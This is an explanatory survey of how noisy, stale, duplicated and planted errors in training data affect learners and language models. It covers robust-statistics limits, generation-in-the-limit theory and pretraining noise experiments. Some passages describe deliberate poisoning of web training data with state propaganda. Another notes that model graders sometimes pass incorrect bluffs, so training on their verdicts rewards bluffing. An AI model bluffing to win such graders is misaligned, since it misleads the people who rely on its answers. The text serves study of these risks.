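# Learning from dirty data: how noisy and erroneous training inputs affect what a learning system acquires

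## Kinds of error in training data and how a learner meets them

Dirty data are records that are wrong, incomplete, out of date, contradictory or repeated. Database managers use the term for problems such as misspelt names and old addresses. In machine learning, it covers the same faults in training data, the examples from which a program learns to perform a task. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text that automated crawlers have copied from the public web. They learn from this text during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Nobody proofreads it first because there is too much of it. The web collection used for the open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025) began with 252.6 billion documents.

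An error's effect on a learner depends on how common the error is, whether other errors agree with it, and where it entered the data.

### How many errors there are, and whether they agree

The noise rate of a data set, written α, is the share of its items that are erroneous. No one knows α for web text, and even for an encyclopedia it takes work to establish a lower limit. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 single facts at random from the English Wikipedia and used a language model to search the rest of the encyclopedia for statements that contradict them. People checked the results and confirmed 23 contradictions, or 3.3%. This is a lower limit because the search misses some contradictions. It also counts contradictions rather than errors, and the two differ because one side of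 a contradiction may well be right and the search can't find a mistake that no other article contradicts.

A random error can't be predicted from the item it affects, so separate errors don't tend to agree. A consistent error follows a rule or recurs in the same form, so a learner can pick it up like any other regularity. Statisticians who study mislabelled examples use finer categories, which *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets* (2019) illustrates with animals. When labels are wrong "completely at random", any class may be mistaken for any other. When they are wrong "at random", the mistake depends on the true class, so people confuse lions with leopards but never with trees. Errors "not at random" also depend on the individual animal, as when only the big yellowish cats are mistaken for lions. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos,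 2026) instead reserves "not at random" for errors that an adversary chooses, so readers can't tell from the phrase alone which kind a writer means.

Many real mistakes fall somewhere between random and consistent. Of the Wikipedia contradictions that Semnani and colleagues collected, 54.7% were numerical, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date. If an off-by-one error is equally likely to be too high or too low, two editors who independently make one on the same year will agree half the time, whereas two who typed a random year from the right century would agree about once in a hundred.

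### Where errors get in

In supervised learning, where people label every example, an error can be in the input (a smeared photograph of a cat) or in the label (a sharp photograph of a cat labeled "dog"). According to *Identifying Mislabeled Instances*, label errors generally do more harm, because an example has only one label but many features, some of them redundant.

Errors also enter earlier, through the choice of what to collect. A collection can give a false picture of the world even when every item in it is correct. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the English part of C4, a widely used web collection, leans heavily on Wikipedia, patents and American news. The multilingual version covers 101 languages, but many of them only thinly, and the text in the smaller ones is much noisier than the English. Collection dates matter too.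 The web pages in *Olmo 3* run to the end of 2024, but its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, almost two years earlier.

### Specimens

Garbled web text comes closest to random error. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trace it to decoding errors, websites' defences against crawlers, and the many sites that nobody maintains. Even this text has some regularity, because a program that reads a page in the wrong character encoding turns the same accented letter into the same pair of symbols every time. Ru and colleagues also observed that certain fragments appear far more often than others in real garbled text.

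Semnani and colleagues found a contradiction in Wikipedia. According to one passage, François de Bourbon-Montpensier became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere dates the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born.

An unpredictable error can become a consistent one when it is copied. An example is "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that began to appear in scientific papers. The software engineer Alexander Magazinov guessed that it came from a two-column article from 1959, when a scanner read straight across from "vegetative" in the left column to "electron microscopy" in the right (Retraction Watch, 2025). In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) add a second source. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and two papers from 2017 and 2019 that use the phrase in English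 look like mistranslations. By April 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers. When Snoswell and his co-authors gave language models the opening words of the original passages, GPT-3 consistently completed them with the phrase, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. This is good evidence that GPT-3 had learned it. They also conclude that GPT-3 learned it from Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages, but this is an inference from what is known about the models' different training sets.

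Stale facts are consistent errors that were once true, such as last year's price on a shop's page. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, but years of older pages consistently show the old map. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 language models and found that at least 20 had learned of the reform. Fourteen of these gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers to plain questions about old addresses. Starting the question with a post-reform date raised the figure, in the best case to 100%, so the models had learned the newer fact but gave the older one by default.

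A duplicate gives its content extra weight, even if nothing in it is false. One page copied fifty times counts as fifty pieces of evidence. Repeated crawls of the same site produce many duplicates, and in *Olmo 3* a search for exact copies removed 67% of the documents that had passed the first filters.

Planted falsehoods differ from all of these in that somebody wants the learner to acquire them. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports an audit of Common Crawl that found material from the Pravda network (a group of Kremlin-linked websites), the Russian broadcaster RT and a Chinese operation. In some cases a major model with downloadable weights could reproduce the material almost word for word. Diochnos distinguishes such poisoning from noise by how the examples are selected. A poisoner chooses which examples to corrupt, within a budget, whereas under noise chance determines which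 examples are open to corruption, even if an adversary then decides what to do with them.

### A lesson without an answer key

An unsupervised learner gets no labels from people. It may group customers by their purchases or predict the next word of a text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats pretraining as density estimation, the standard unsupervised problem of estimating the probability distribution that data came from. The model learns from the data and is also scored against them, so if it predicts "vegetative electron microscopy" where a bad paper uses the phrase, the prediction counts as correct.

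Pretraining text does not label statements as valid or erroneous, unlike the problem that Kalai and colleagues construct for their proofs. In that problem, "There are 2 D's in LADDER" is labelled valid and "There are 3 L's in SPELL" is labelled an error. A learner without such labels can in principle notice that two pages about a duke disagree, but the disagreement does not show which is right. A Wikipedia editor who wants to know has to check the original sources.

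The difference between input and target also largely disappears in a language model, because each token (a word or piece of a word) is first the target of a prediction and then part of the input for later predictions. If a text gives a wrong year, the model is trained to predict that year and then to predict the rest of the page with the wrong year as context.

### Next-token loss

Training adjusts the model so as to lower the next-token loss, the average penalty for the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If x is the text so far and w the next token, the penalty is

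−log p(w | x)

which is zero when the model gave w a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

Suppose that 100 pages contain the words "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in", that 90 continue with 1932, which is correct, and that 10 continue with 1923. Treat each year as one token, and suppose nothing earlier on the pages distinguishes the two groups. A model that gives 1932 the probability q and 1923 the rest has an average loss, in natural logarithms, of

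−0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

The average loss is 0.693 when q is 0.5 and 0.470 when q is 0.99. It reaches its minimum of 0.325 when q is 0.9, because the slope is zero only where 0.9/q equals 0.1/(1 − q). If the model were certain of the true date, the first page with 1923 would carry an infinite penalty. The loss is therefore lowest for a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its data. If that model draws its answers in proportion to its probabilities, it gives the wrong year 10% of the time.

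The answer also depends on how it is drawn. A system that always outputs the most probable token would answer 1932 every time. If 60 of the 100 pages are wrong but scatter over 60 different years, each wrong year gets 1% and the right year, with 40%, still comes first. If all 60 give 1923 instead, the noise rate is the same but the most probable answer is false.

Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect trained models to match their data roughly this closely. If the loss would fall when the probabilities of all statements above some threshold were scaled up or down together, training has not yet reached a minimum. A model at the minimum should therefore be calibrated, in the limited sense that the total probability it gives to those statements equals their actual share of the data. OpenAI's published measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this argument, since the pretrained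 model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning. The 10% in the example thus describes a model fresh from pretraining better than a finished chatbot, because later training has removed some common misconceptions from the chatbot.

Some of a model's wrong answers don't come from errors in its training data. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model trained on clean text will still make mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays. Dirty data should raise that figure, so the number of false answers a model gives is a poor measure of how dirty its training data were.

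### The contamination model

The usual way of writing down a mixture of good and bad data bears the name of the statistician Peter Huber:

P_mixed = (1 − α) P_clean + α P_noise

Here P_clean is the distribution of correct items, P_noise is the distribution of erroneous ones, and P_mixed is the distribution of what the learner receives. Each item comes from P_noise with probability α and from P_clean otherwise. The formula covers consistent errors as well as random ones. In the bridge example, α is 0.1 and P_noise always produces 1923. For gibberish, P_noise is spread over millions of meaningless strings.

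Ru and colleagues apply it to pretraining, with random sequences of tokens as the noise. They also assume that clean text and noise never share an opening. This seems fair for gibberish, but it fails for the bridge example because the wrong pages and the right ones share every word up to the year.

In the formula, the error does not depend on the item. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, describe the source of the errors as an adversary. In Huber's model, this adversary can only add bad items, and does so without regard to the clean ones. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) states a further restriction, that the bad items must be drawn independently of each other. In the "strong" model that Diakonikolas and Kane prefer, the adversary inspects the whole sample, removes up to a fixed fraction of it and replaces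 what it removed with any items it chooses.

The restriction matters even for ordinary faults. Suppose a tenth of the pages in a collection have two columns, and a scanner garbles half of those pages and no others. It damages 5% of all pages, so α should be 0.05. But with that α, the formula requires intact two-column pages to make up at least 9.5% of the result, and they make up only 5%. The formula fits only if α is raised to 0.5, which means counting half of the undamaged single-column pages as noise. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) makes the general point that when the contamination rate varies from item to item, the clean part can fall below the level that Huber's formula guarantees, and the two models are then not comparable. A theorem that assumes the formula is therefore a better guide to web gibberish than to scanning faults or falsehoods aimed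 at particular subjects.

### Errors after deployment

Some systems go on learning once they are in use, and part of what they learn from is then their own work.

In the simplest arrangement, a system trains on its own answers, called pseudo-labels, which it treats as correct. Diochnos points out that the model may be biased on some parts of its subject, and that its labels there can be wrong more than half the time. These errors tend to be consistent with one another because they all come from the same model.

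When a system learns from feedback, errors can come from the verifier, which is whatever decides whether an output is right or wrong. The verifier may be a person, a suite of software tests or another model. Its false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs it passes, and its false negative rate is the share of right outputs it rejects. Kalai and colleagues note that several well-known benchmarks use language models as graders, and that these graders occasionally mark an incorrect bluff as correct. A system trained on such verdicts gets the same feedback for a bluff that passes as for a right answer.

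The third way an error can reach a learner is through an agent's memory, which leaves the model unchanged. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools, and its memory consists of records or lessons stored outside the model for use in later tasks. *Learning to Remember* (2026) lists what this memory can hold, including traces of past interactions, rewards, failures and pieces of code. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) describes the agent as drawing each action from a probability distribution that depends on its instructions, its current observations and whatever it retrieves from memory, while the model's parameters stay frozen. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) likewise attributes the whole effect of memory to this retrieval. A false record can therefore cause harm on the next task that retrieves it, with no training in between, but a person who finds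 the record can delete it. An error in the model's weights can't be located and deleted in this way. Later training does remove some of the misconceptions a model picked up from the web, so DFRLab's claim that the only fix is to train the model again from the start is probably too strong.

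## How much error can be tolerated in principle

Some errors matter less as a data set grows, while others leave a mistake in the result that no amount of data can remove. Statisticians and computer scientists have proved which errors are of which kind for several simple types of learning, the simplest being estimating an average.

### One wild value

Suppose five people measure a table and get 148, 149, 150, 151 and 152 centimetres. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 150. If the last person types 1520 instead of 152, the mean jumps to 423.6 while the median stays at 150. A larger error could move the mean any distance. The median can be moved that way only if at least three of the five values are wrong, because the middle value may then be a wrong one.

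An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of arbitrary values in a sample that can move its estimate any distance from the truth. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) credits the finite-sample version of this definition to Donoho and Huber in 1983. A single arbitrary value is enough to move the mean any distance, so the mean's breakdown point falls to zero as the sample grows, while the median's is one half.

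Even when an estimator has a high breakdown point, errors can still shift its estimate by a limited amount. Suppose the good values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a tenth of all values are errors, all far too high. The median of the whole set then lies above 50/90, or 55.6%, of the good values, which puts it 0.14 standard deviations above the true mean. Collecting more data with the same share of errors would not remove this shift. If the errors were split evenly between far too high and far too low, they would cancel out and the median would stay at the true mean.

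No other method does better in the worst case. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why with two bell curves whose means differ slightly. Whoever chooses the errors can add to each curve what the other has in excess, making the two mixtures identical. With α at 0.1, this works for means up to 0.28 standard deviations apart. Someone who sees only the mixture can't tell which curve is real, so any estimate must be off by at least 0.14 standard deviations in one of the two cases. The unavoidable error is proportional to α when α is small, even against the limited adversary of Huber's model.

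### Many dimensions

Machine-learning examples are usually long lists of numbers. Suppose each example has d independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. With n clean examples, the sample mean lies within about √(d/n) of the true mean. For d = 10,000, a million examples reduce the error to about 0.1.

If a tenth of the examples are bad, an obvious remedy is to take the median of each coordinate separately. Each median can be off by 0.14, as before, so over 10,000 coordinates the estimate can be 0.14 × √10,000, or 14, away from the true mean. Diakonikolas and Kane compare this method with several others. The table gives the worst-case error that remains with unlimited data, leaving out constant factors.

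| Method | Remaining error | Fast to compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | unlimited | yes |
| Median of each coordinate | α√d | yes |
| Geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the data) | α√d | yes |
| Tukey median (a point near the middle of the data from every direction) | α | no fast method known |
| Filtering, if clean data have tails no heavier than a bell curve's | α√log(1/α) | yes |
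| Filtering, if only a limit on the clean data's variance is known | √α | yes |

Until 2016, no efficient method had an error that didn't grow with the data's dimension, d. According to *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018), every efficient method known before 2016 could tolerate only a negligible share of outliers in high dimensions.

Harmful examples can be hard to detect because they needn't look unusual. In 10,000 dimensions, a good example typically lies about √10,000 = 100 from the mean. An adversary can place the bad tenth of the examples at the same distance, all in one direction, which moves the sample mean by 0.1 × 100 = 10. Deleting examples that lie unusually far from the mean would remove none of the bad ones.

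Filtering instead checks whether the errors share a direction. If the bad examples all shift the mean the same way, the data must vary far more in that direction than in any other. Here the variance in that direction is about 900, compared with 1 for clean data. The algorithm finds the direction of greatest variance and returns the mean if the variance there is close to that of clean data. Otherwise, it removes or down-weights the examples furthest out in that direction and repeats the process. It removes some good examples too, but the rule guarantees that it removes more bad ones. Bad examples scattered in random directions stay in the data, where they do little harm because their effects on the mean largely cancel. The remaining error in the example is some constant times 0.15, whatever the dimension.

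This is the clearest mathematical case of the difference between random and consistent errors. Errors are harmful when they agree with one another, but that agreement also lets an algorithm detect them. Detection requires knowing how much clean data vary, which is a mild assumption for measurements but a strong one for web pages.

Knowing more about the errors can change how much additional data helps. In mean-shift contamination, which *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) studies for Gaussian data (bell curves), each outlier comes from a copy of the clean distribution shifted by an arbitrary amount, so the outliers have a known shape. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026) notes that the error can then go to zero, at least for the standard cases of Gaussian and Laplace data. To reach an error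 of ρ at a fixed contamination rate, however, *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) gives the number of examples as roughly d/ρ² plus a term that grows like e raised to a multiple of 1/ρ². If that multiple is 1, the second term is about 9 million for an error of 0.25 and 72 billion for an error of 0.2. More data can therefore remove this kind of error in theory, but can hardly achieve more than modest accuracy in practice.

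### Wrong labels

Supervised learning provides a benchmark, because there the theory is old and exact. Suppose that a coin flip with probability η reverses each yes-or-no label, independently of everything else. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird showed in *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988) that a learner can still find a good rule by choosing the one that disagrees least often with the labels. The number of examples that guarantees success grows as

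1/(1 − 2η)²

Random label noise makes it harder to tell a perfect rule from a flawed one. If a fraction η of the labels are flipped at random, a perfect rule disagrees with the labels at a rate of η, and a rule with a true error rate of ε disagrees at a rate of η + ε(1 − 2η). At η = 0.4, a perfect rule disagrees with 40% of the labels and a rule that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 42%. The noise has shrunk the gap from ten percentage points to two, and detecting a gap one-fifth the size takes 25 times as many examples. At η = 0.5, the gap vanishes and the labels carry no information about which rule is correct.

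If an adversary controls the bad examples, the limit is far lower. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993) that no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε once the share of malicious examples reaches

ε/(1 + ε)

Suppose two rules differ on only one kind of case, which occurs with probability ε, and an adversary controls a share β of the training examples. If the adversary uses its whole share to present that case with the wrong label, correctly labeled examples of the case make up (1 − β)ε of the data and mislabeled ones make up β. These shares are equal when β = ε/(1 + ε), and the data then fit both rules equally well. A learner that must be right 90% of the time can therefore tolerate at most about 9% malicious examples, and one that must be right 99% of the time can tolerate just under 1%. With enough data, the same learners could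 tolerate random flips in 40% of the labels.

### A game for learners without labels

Theorists study what a system could in principle learn from unlabelled text through a game called language generation in the limit, which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024. A "language" is any infinite set of strings. The two players, an adversary and a generator, both know a numbered list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one as the target and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the generator must output a new one, and it is never told whether it was right. The generator wins if, from some point on, everything it outputs is an unseen string of the target language.

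Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the generator can win for every countable collection, meaning any collection whose languages can be numbered. That includes the collection of all languages that some computer program could list. The result surprised people because in an older game, which E. Mark Gold published in 1967, the learner had to name the target language, and that is impossible even for quite simple collections.

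In *Generation from Noisy Examples*, Raman and Raman (2025) let the adversary insert a finite number of false strings without marking them. The generator can still win for every countable collection. One way to see this is that the last false string eventually falls in the older half of the examples, so the newer half is clean and the generator can work from it alone.

Even one false string, however, can remove any fixed limit on how many examples the generator needs. Suppose that strings come in d topics and that candidate language i contains every string except those on topic i. With clean data, a single example is enough. If it is about topic 3, the target can't be language 3, so every remaining candidate contains topic 3 and the generator can stay on that topic forever. Now suppose that one example may be false. If the adversary shows one string from each of the d topics, any of them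 could be the false one, so no topic is safe until one comes up a second time. That can take d + 1 examples. If the collection contains a group of languages like this for every d, no number of examples fixed in advance will always be enough.

Raman and Raman construct a collection that allows a fixed deadline with clean data but not with one false string. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, add that further false strings do not change which collections allow a deadline. A collection that allows one despite a single false string also allows one despite a thousand, though it may be later. The same holds if the deadline may depend on the target language but not on the order of the examples.

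### Endless errors

The number of errors in web text grows with the amount of text. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, therefore allow infinitely many errors. The adversary may also omit any number of the target's strings, provided that infinitely many still appear. They prove that generation remains possible for every countable collection of languages exactly when the share of false strings among the first n examples tends to zero as n grows. False strings at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would meet this condition. There would be infinitely many of them, but only 20 among the first million examples.

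The topics show what goes wrong if the share doesn't vanish. Let the adversary go through the d topics in rotation, one string from each. Whichever language is the target, exactly 1/d of the examples are false, and there is no topic on which the generator can ever be safe. With a large enough d, this works for an error share as small as one likes. (The example that Mehrotra and colleagues print has each language contain only one topic, which gives the stated error share for two topics but not for more. Languages that each leave one topic out make the argument work.)

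Some collections of candidates can tolerate a constant share of errors. Mehrotra and colleagues show that generation remains possible if every finite group of candidates that all fit the data, allowing for the permitted share of errors, has infinitely many strings in common. Small collections always meet this condition. With nine candidates and 10% errors, for example, each candidate that fits lacks at most a tenth of the examples, so even if all nine fit, at least a tenth of the examples belong to all of them.

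The proof for the vanishing case shows how a learner can use unreliable data. Two false strings are enough to defeat the natural approach, which is to discard every candidate language that conflicts with an example. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a target consisting of the positive whole numbers, with −1 and −2 included as false examples. The collection contains other languages that include −1, −2, a long run of positive numbers and every number from −100 downwards. Once the false examples have appeared, the true language no longer fits the data, but at each step one of these other languages fits all the examples so far. A generator that requires a perfect fit therefore outputs −100, −101, −102 and so on for ever.

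Their algorithm ranks the candidates instead of discarding them. Language number i gets an error allowance of 1/2^(i+1), so the allowances are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and they add up to one half. Let N_i be the step since which the share of examples outside language i has stayed within its allowance. The language's score is

i + N_i

and low scores rank first. A language that keeps exceeding its allowance sees its score rise without end. The target's error share tends to zero, so its score eventually settles at some number p. Only the first p languages can have a score of p or less, because a score is never smaller than the language's own number. After some time, then, the languages that rank ahead of the target or level with it form a fixed, finite group, and each of them keeps within its allowance from then on.

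At least half of the examples belong to all the languages in this group at once, and since the examples never stop, these languages have infinitely many strings in common. The generator works down the ranking, keeps only the strings that every language so far contains, and stops before the set becomes finite. It then outputs an unseen string from that set. The target is one of the languages already considered, so the output is valid. The argument still holds if the examples omit some of the target's strings.

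Two papers extend these results. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) builds on a method from Mehrotra and colleagues to obtain a generator that tolerates the same false and missing strings while revealing little about any single example. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) allow any number of false strings, but only ones the generator itself produced earlier. Every countable collection remains generable in the limit. Collections that had one deadline for all targets still have one, but those whose deadline depended on the target can lose it.

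### Covering the language

A generator can win this game with useless output. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that, for English, it could do so by producing "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei therefore introduced a measure of coverage called density. With the target's strings listed in a fixed order of importance, density is the share of the first n that the generator produced before they appeared in the data. The lower density is the share that it can sustain as n grows.

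On clean data, the best possible figure for a deterministic generator is 1/2, because the adversary can always reveal the most important string that has not yet appeared. Kleinberg and Wei first reached 1/8 and later 1/2. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a much simpler algorithm for 1/2 and shows that a randomized generator can reach 1 − 1/e, about 63%, if the adversary must fix the order of its strings beforehand. Mehrotra and colleagues proved that any such guarantee for all countable collections also holds, unchanged, when the data has finitely many false or missing strings. They quoted 1/8, the best figure then known, but their theorem now gives 1/2.

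Infinitely many errors destroy the guarantee, even if their share of the data tends to zero. Suppose the target is either all the whole numbers or only the primes. The adversary reveals primes, except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where it reveals the next number that isn't prime. This list is complete and free of errors if the target is all the whole numbers, and has a vanishing share of errors if the target is the primes. The generator can't tell the two cases apart, so to be correct in both, it must eventually output only primes. But the primes' share of the whole numbers tends to zero, so if the target is all the whole numbers, the generator covers almost none of it.

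Coverage tolerates less error in the training data than validity does. A cautious generator can stick to strings that are valid under every plausible candidate, but a generator with good coverage must also produce strings it has rarely seen, and these can be indistinguishable from rare errors.

A trained model's weights are fixed while people use it, so density over a whole run of outputs is not quite the right measure. Mehrotra and colleagues also measure how much of the language the generator could produce at a single moment. Sustained coverage in this sense is more fragile, since with the same two candidates, finitely many false or missing strings are enough to rule it out.

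The adversary in the prime-number example presents numbers in a very odd order. By step 1,024 it has revealed 11 numbers that aren't prime and more than a thousand primes, some of them above 8,000. Mehrotra and colleagues forbid such orders. If the fixed order runs from easy strings to hard ones, the true string shown at step n must be among the first M × n strings of the target, for some constant M. The adversary can therefore run ahead of the fixed order only by a constant factor. Showing only primes eventually breaks this rule, because the gaps between primes grow on average.

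Under this rule, the generator regains coverage despite unlimited omissions and infinitely many errors, provided that the share of errors tends to zero. Its density at a single moment can be arbitrarily close to 1/M, and the guarantee over a whole run is half of that. For example, suppose that M = 2 and that the languages the generator relies on together reject at most 2% of the examples. Then at least 980 of the first 1,000 examples belong to all these languages, and they all lie among the first 2,000 strings of the target. The generator's set therefore covers at least 49% of those strings. The generator still fails if the share of errors stays constant, even when the examples are in perfect order.

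Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why it helps to train language models on easier material first, a practice called curriculum learning. The theorem supports this only weakly. The algorithm works because the order of the strings stops common material from crowding out the rest of the language, and "easy" could mean anything that produces a suitable order. The algorithm also needs to know M.

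### From the game to a trained model

Most of these theorems are recent, and some published proofs contain slips. Li and Zhang (2026; not the Li and Zhang cited above) are translating the field's results into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their library, *GenLimitLib*, covers 30 papers and 405 claims, of which 217 are fully formalised. They found a gap in one published proof and repaired it without changing the theorem, and they list 14 claims that are inconsistent or contradicted as currently stated.

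Even a correct theorem is harder to apply to a language model. The first obstacle is the condition that the share of errors falls towards zero as a collection of text grows. Nobody has shown that this happens in web text, and the contradictions that Semnani and colleagues found in Wikipedia suggest that a few per cent is normal even in carefully edited text. If the share of errors stays constant, the general guarantee fails. But the sets of candidate languages for which it fails are contrived, because the candidates must disagree about which examples are false and have almost nothing in common. Nearly any two accounts of English that leave out garbled pages would share an enormous number of sentences.

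The generator in the game also has resources that no real system has. Its initial list of candidates is certain to include the right one. The algorithm that handles endless errors must determine whether several infinite languages share infinitely many strings, which no computer program can do in general. The generator also has unlimited time, and the theorems for countable collections set no common limit on how many mistakes it makes before it stops making them.

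The most important difference is that it aims to avoid any string that a highly ranked candidate excludes, however often that string appears in the data. A language model in pretraining instead learns to match the frequencies in its data, errors included, as in the Sydney Harbour Bridge example. The theorems establish that some procedure could extract a stream of valid strings from imperfect data, but only experiments on trained models can settle whether ordinary training is such a procedure. Mehrotra and colleagues leave open a version of the game that is closer to practice, in which the generator may keep making mistakes as long as their share tends to zero.

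## What random noise does to a language model in training

Developers filter web text before pretraining, but some garbled text remains in the training data. In one set of experiments, a fifth of the data could be meaningless with almost no effect on the loss, but in another, some training runs failed outright when only a twentieth of the data was meaningless.

### Noise kept apart from the text

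Ru and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, on OpenWebText, a public collection of about 8 billion tokens. This version has 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To imitate garbled pages, they drew tokens almost evenly from the model's vocabulary of 50,256, except that about a hundred were more common. They mixed in this noise so that it made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data, then measured the next-token loss on clean text held back from training. The loss rose by about 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise.

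These increases are small. At a loss of 2.9, roughly what GPT-2 reaches on this text, an increase of 0.2% means the model gives the correct next token about 0.6% less probability on average. An increase of 1% means about 3% less. Training never broke down, and the loss kept falling until training ended. In a check with a 774-million-parameter model, the loss after 100,000 steps was 2.83 with 5% noise and 2.82 without noise. However, Ru and colleagues trained only one small model per setting, so part of a difference as small as 0.2% could be due to chance.

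They added the noise as a single block at the end of the training set. The program they adapted, nanoGPT, normally reads stretches of 1,024 tokens from random places in the data, so nearly every stretch would have been all text or all noise.

### Why it can cost so little

For any mixture of text and noise, the average loss is a weighted sum:

loss on the mixture = (1 − α) × loss on clean text + α × loss on noise

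Ru and colleagues derive this sum by assuming that clean text and noise never share a context, though the sum holds without that assumption. The assumption matters because a model's prediction depends only on the context. After "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in", the model can predict a year, and after a line of gibberish it can spread its probability over the whole vocabulary. These predictions don't interfere with each other, so a model with unlimited capacity would predict clean text just as well despite the noise. The first few tokens of a stretch could come from either source, but a short run of random tokens is enough to identify it as noise.

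A real model has limited capacity, and learning the noise may cost it some accuracy on text. Let p_c be the typical probability that it gives to the next token of clean text, and p_n the same for noise. Suppose it can raise p_n by ε/k if it lowers p_c by ε. The number k is then an exchange rate, and for small changes the trade reduces the total loss only if

α / (k p_n) > (1 − α) / p_c

At a loss of 2.9, p_c is 0.055. For noise spread evenly over the vocabulary, p_n is about 0.00002. With 5% noise, the trade stops paying once k exceeds about 150, and the best model then ignores the noise altogether. If k is smaller, the best model lowers p_c by αp_c − (1 − α)kp_n. This can't exceed αp_c, so the loss on clean text rises by at most

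−ln(1 − α)

The limit is 0.051 at 5% noise and 0.223 at 20%. The measured increases were only about an eighth of that.

Ru and colleagues found k to be well above 1 in their runs, and the loss on the noise fell very slowly, which suggests that the model learned little about it. But they calculate k by comparing a model trained on clean data with one trained on noisy data, so it is not a fixed property of a type of noise. Their lower limit for k also contains the increase in clean loss that the theorem is meant to bound. The theorem therefore describes when noise will raise the clean loss only slightly, but it does not prove that this will happen.

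### Lost steps and hidden harm

Noise also uses up training time. In a run of 300,000 steps with 20% noise, the model learns nothing about language from about 60,000 steps' worth of tokens. The differences in loss were even smaller when Ru and colleagues compared their models after equal amounts of training on clean text.

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, offer a formula that helps to separate lost training from other damage:

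loss = A/N^a + B/(D^b Q^c) + E

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and Q the quality of the data, which can be defined as the share of uncorrupted tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. If corrupted tokens only did harm by taking the place of good ones, c would equal b, because D × Q is the number of good tokens. In the paper's experiments, the effective amount of data shrank more slowly than its quality.

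The constants quoted from earlier work allow a rough check on the GPT-2 results. The data term in the loss is 410.7/D^0.28, where D is the number of training tokens, and the GPT-2 runs processed about 197 billion. Removing 5% of those tokens should raise the loss by 0.004, and removing 20% should raise it by 0.018. The measured increases were about 0.006 and 0.029, so the missing tokens probably account for more than half of the increase. The check is only rough because the formula assumes fresh text, whereas these models went through the same text about 24 times.

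Repetition also complicates the comparison. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) argues that replacing some tokens at random hurts a model at first but can help once it has begun to memorise limited text. Noise in separate blocks may not have this benefit. Even so, the GPT-2 models trained with noise predicted text from arXiv and Wikipedia slightly better than the one trained without it, which Ru and colleagues had not expected.

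They also found a case in which the loss was misleading. They drew noise tokens from a bell curve instead of uniformly, so that about 95% of the noise came from some 2,000 neighbouring entries in the vocabulary. This Gaussian noise was easier to predict, and at 5% it raised the loss on clean text less than uniform noise did, as the theory predicts. They then froze each model and trained a simple linear classifier on its internal features for four later tasks, such as judging whether a film review is favourable. Average accuracy was 71.2% for the clean model, 71.1% with 5% uniform noise and 69.8% with Gaussian noise.

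With a larger classifier, the Gaussian model scored 71.1% and the clean one 71.0%. The useful information was apparently still in the model, but was harder to extract with a linear classifier. Ru and colleagues propose adding a term to the classifier's training to reverse the drop. They trained only one Gaussian model, so the drop itself still needs to be replicated.

### When training fails

Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, scattered noise inside documents instead. They trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters on part of the text used to train Meta's Llama 4. They ran each set-up with 20 random seeds, which give the model different starting weights, because identical set-ups can turn out differently. A run counted as failed, or diverged, if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its lowest value so far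 for at least 600 steps in a row. No run failed on clean text with the same settings, at any model size.

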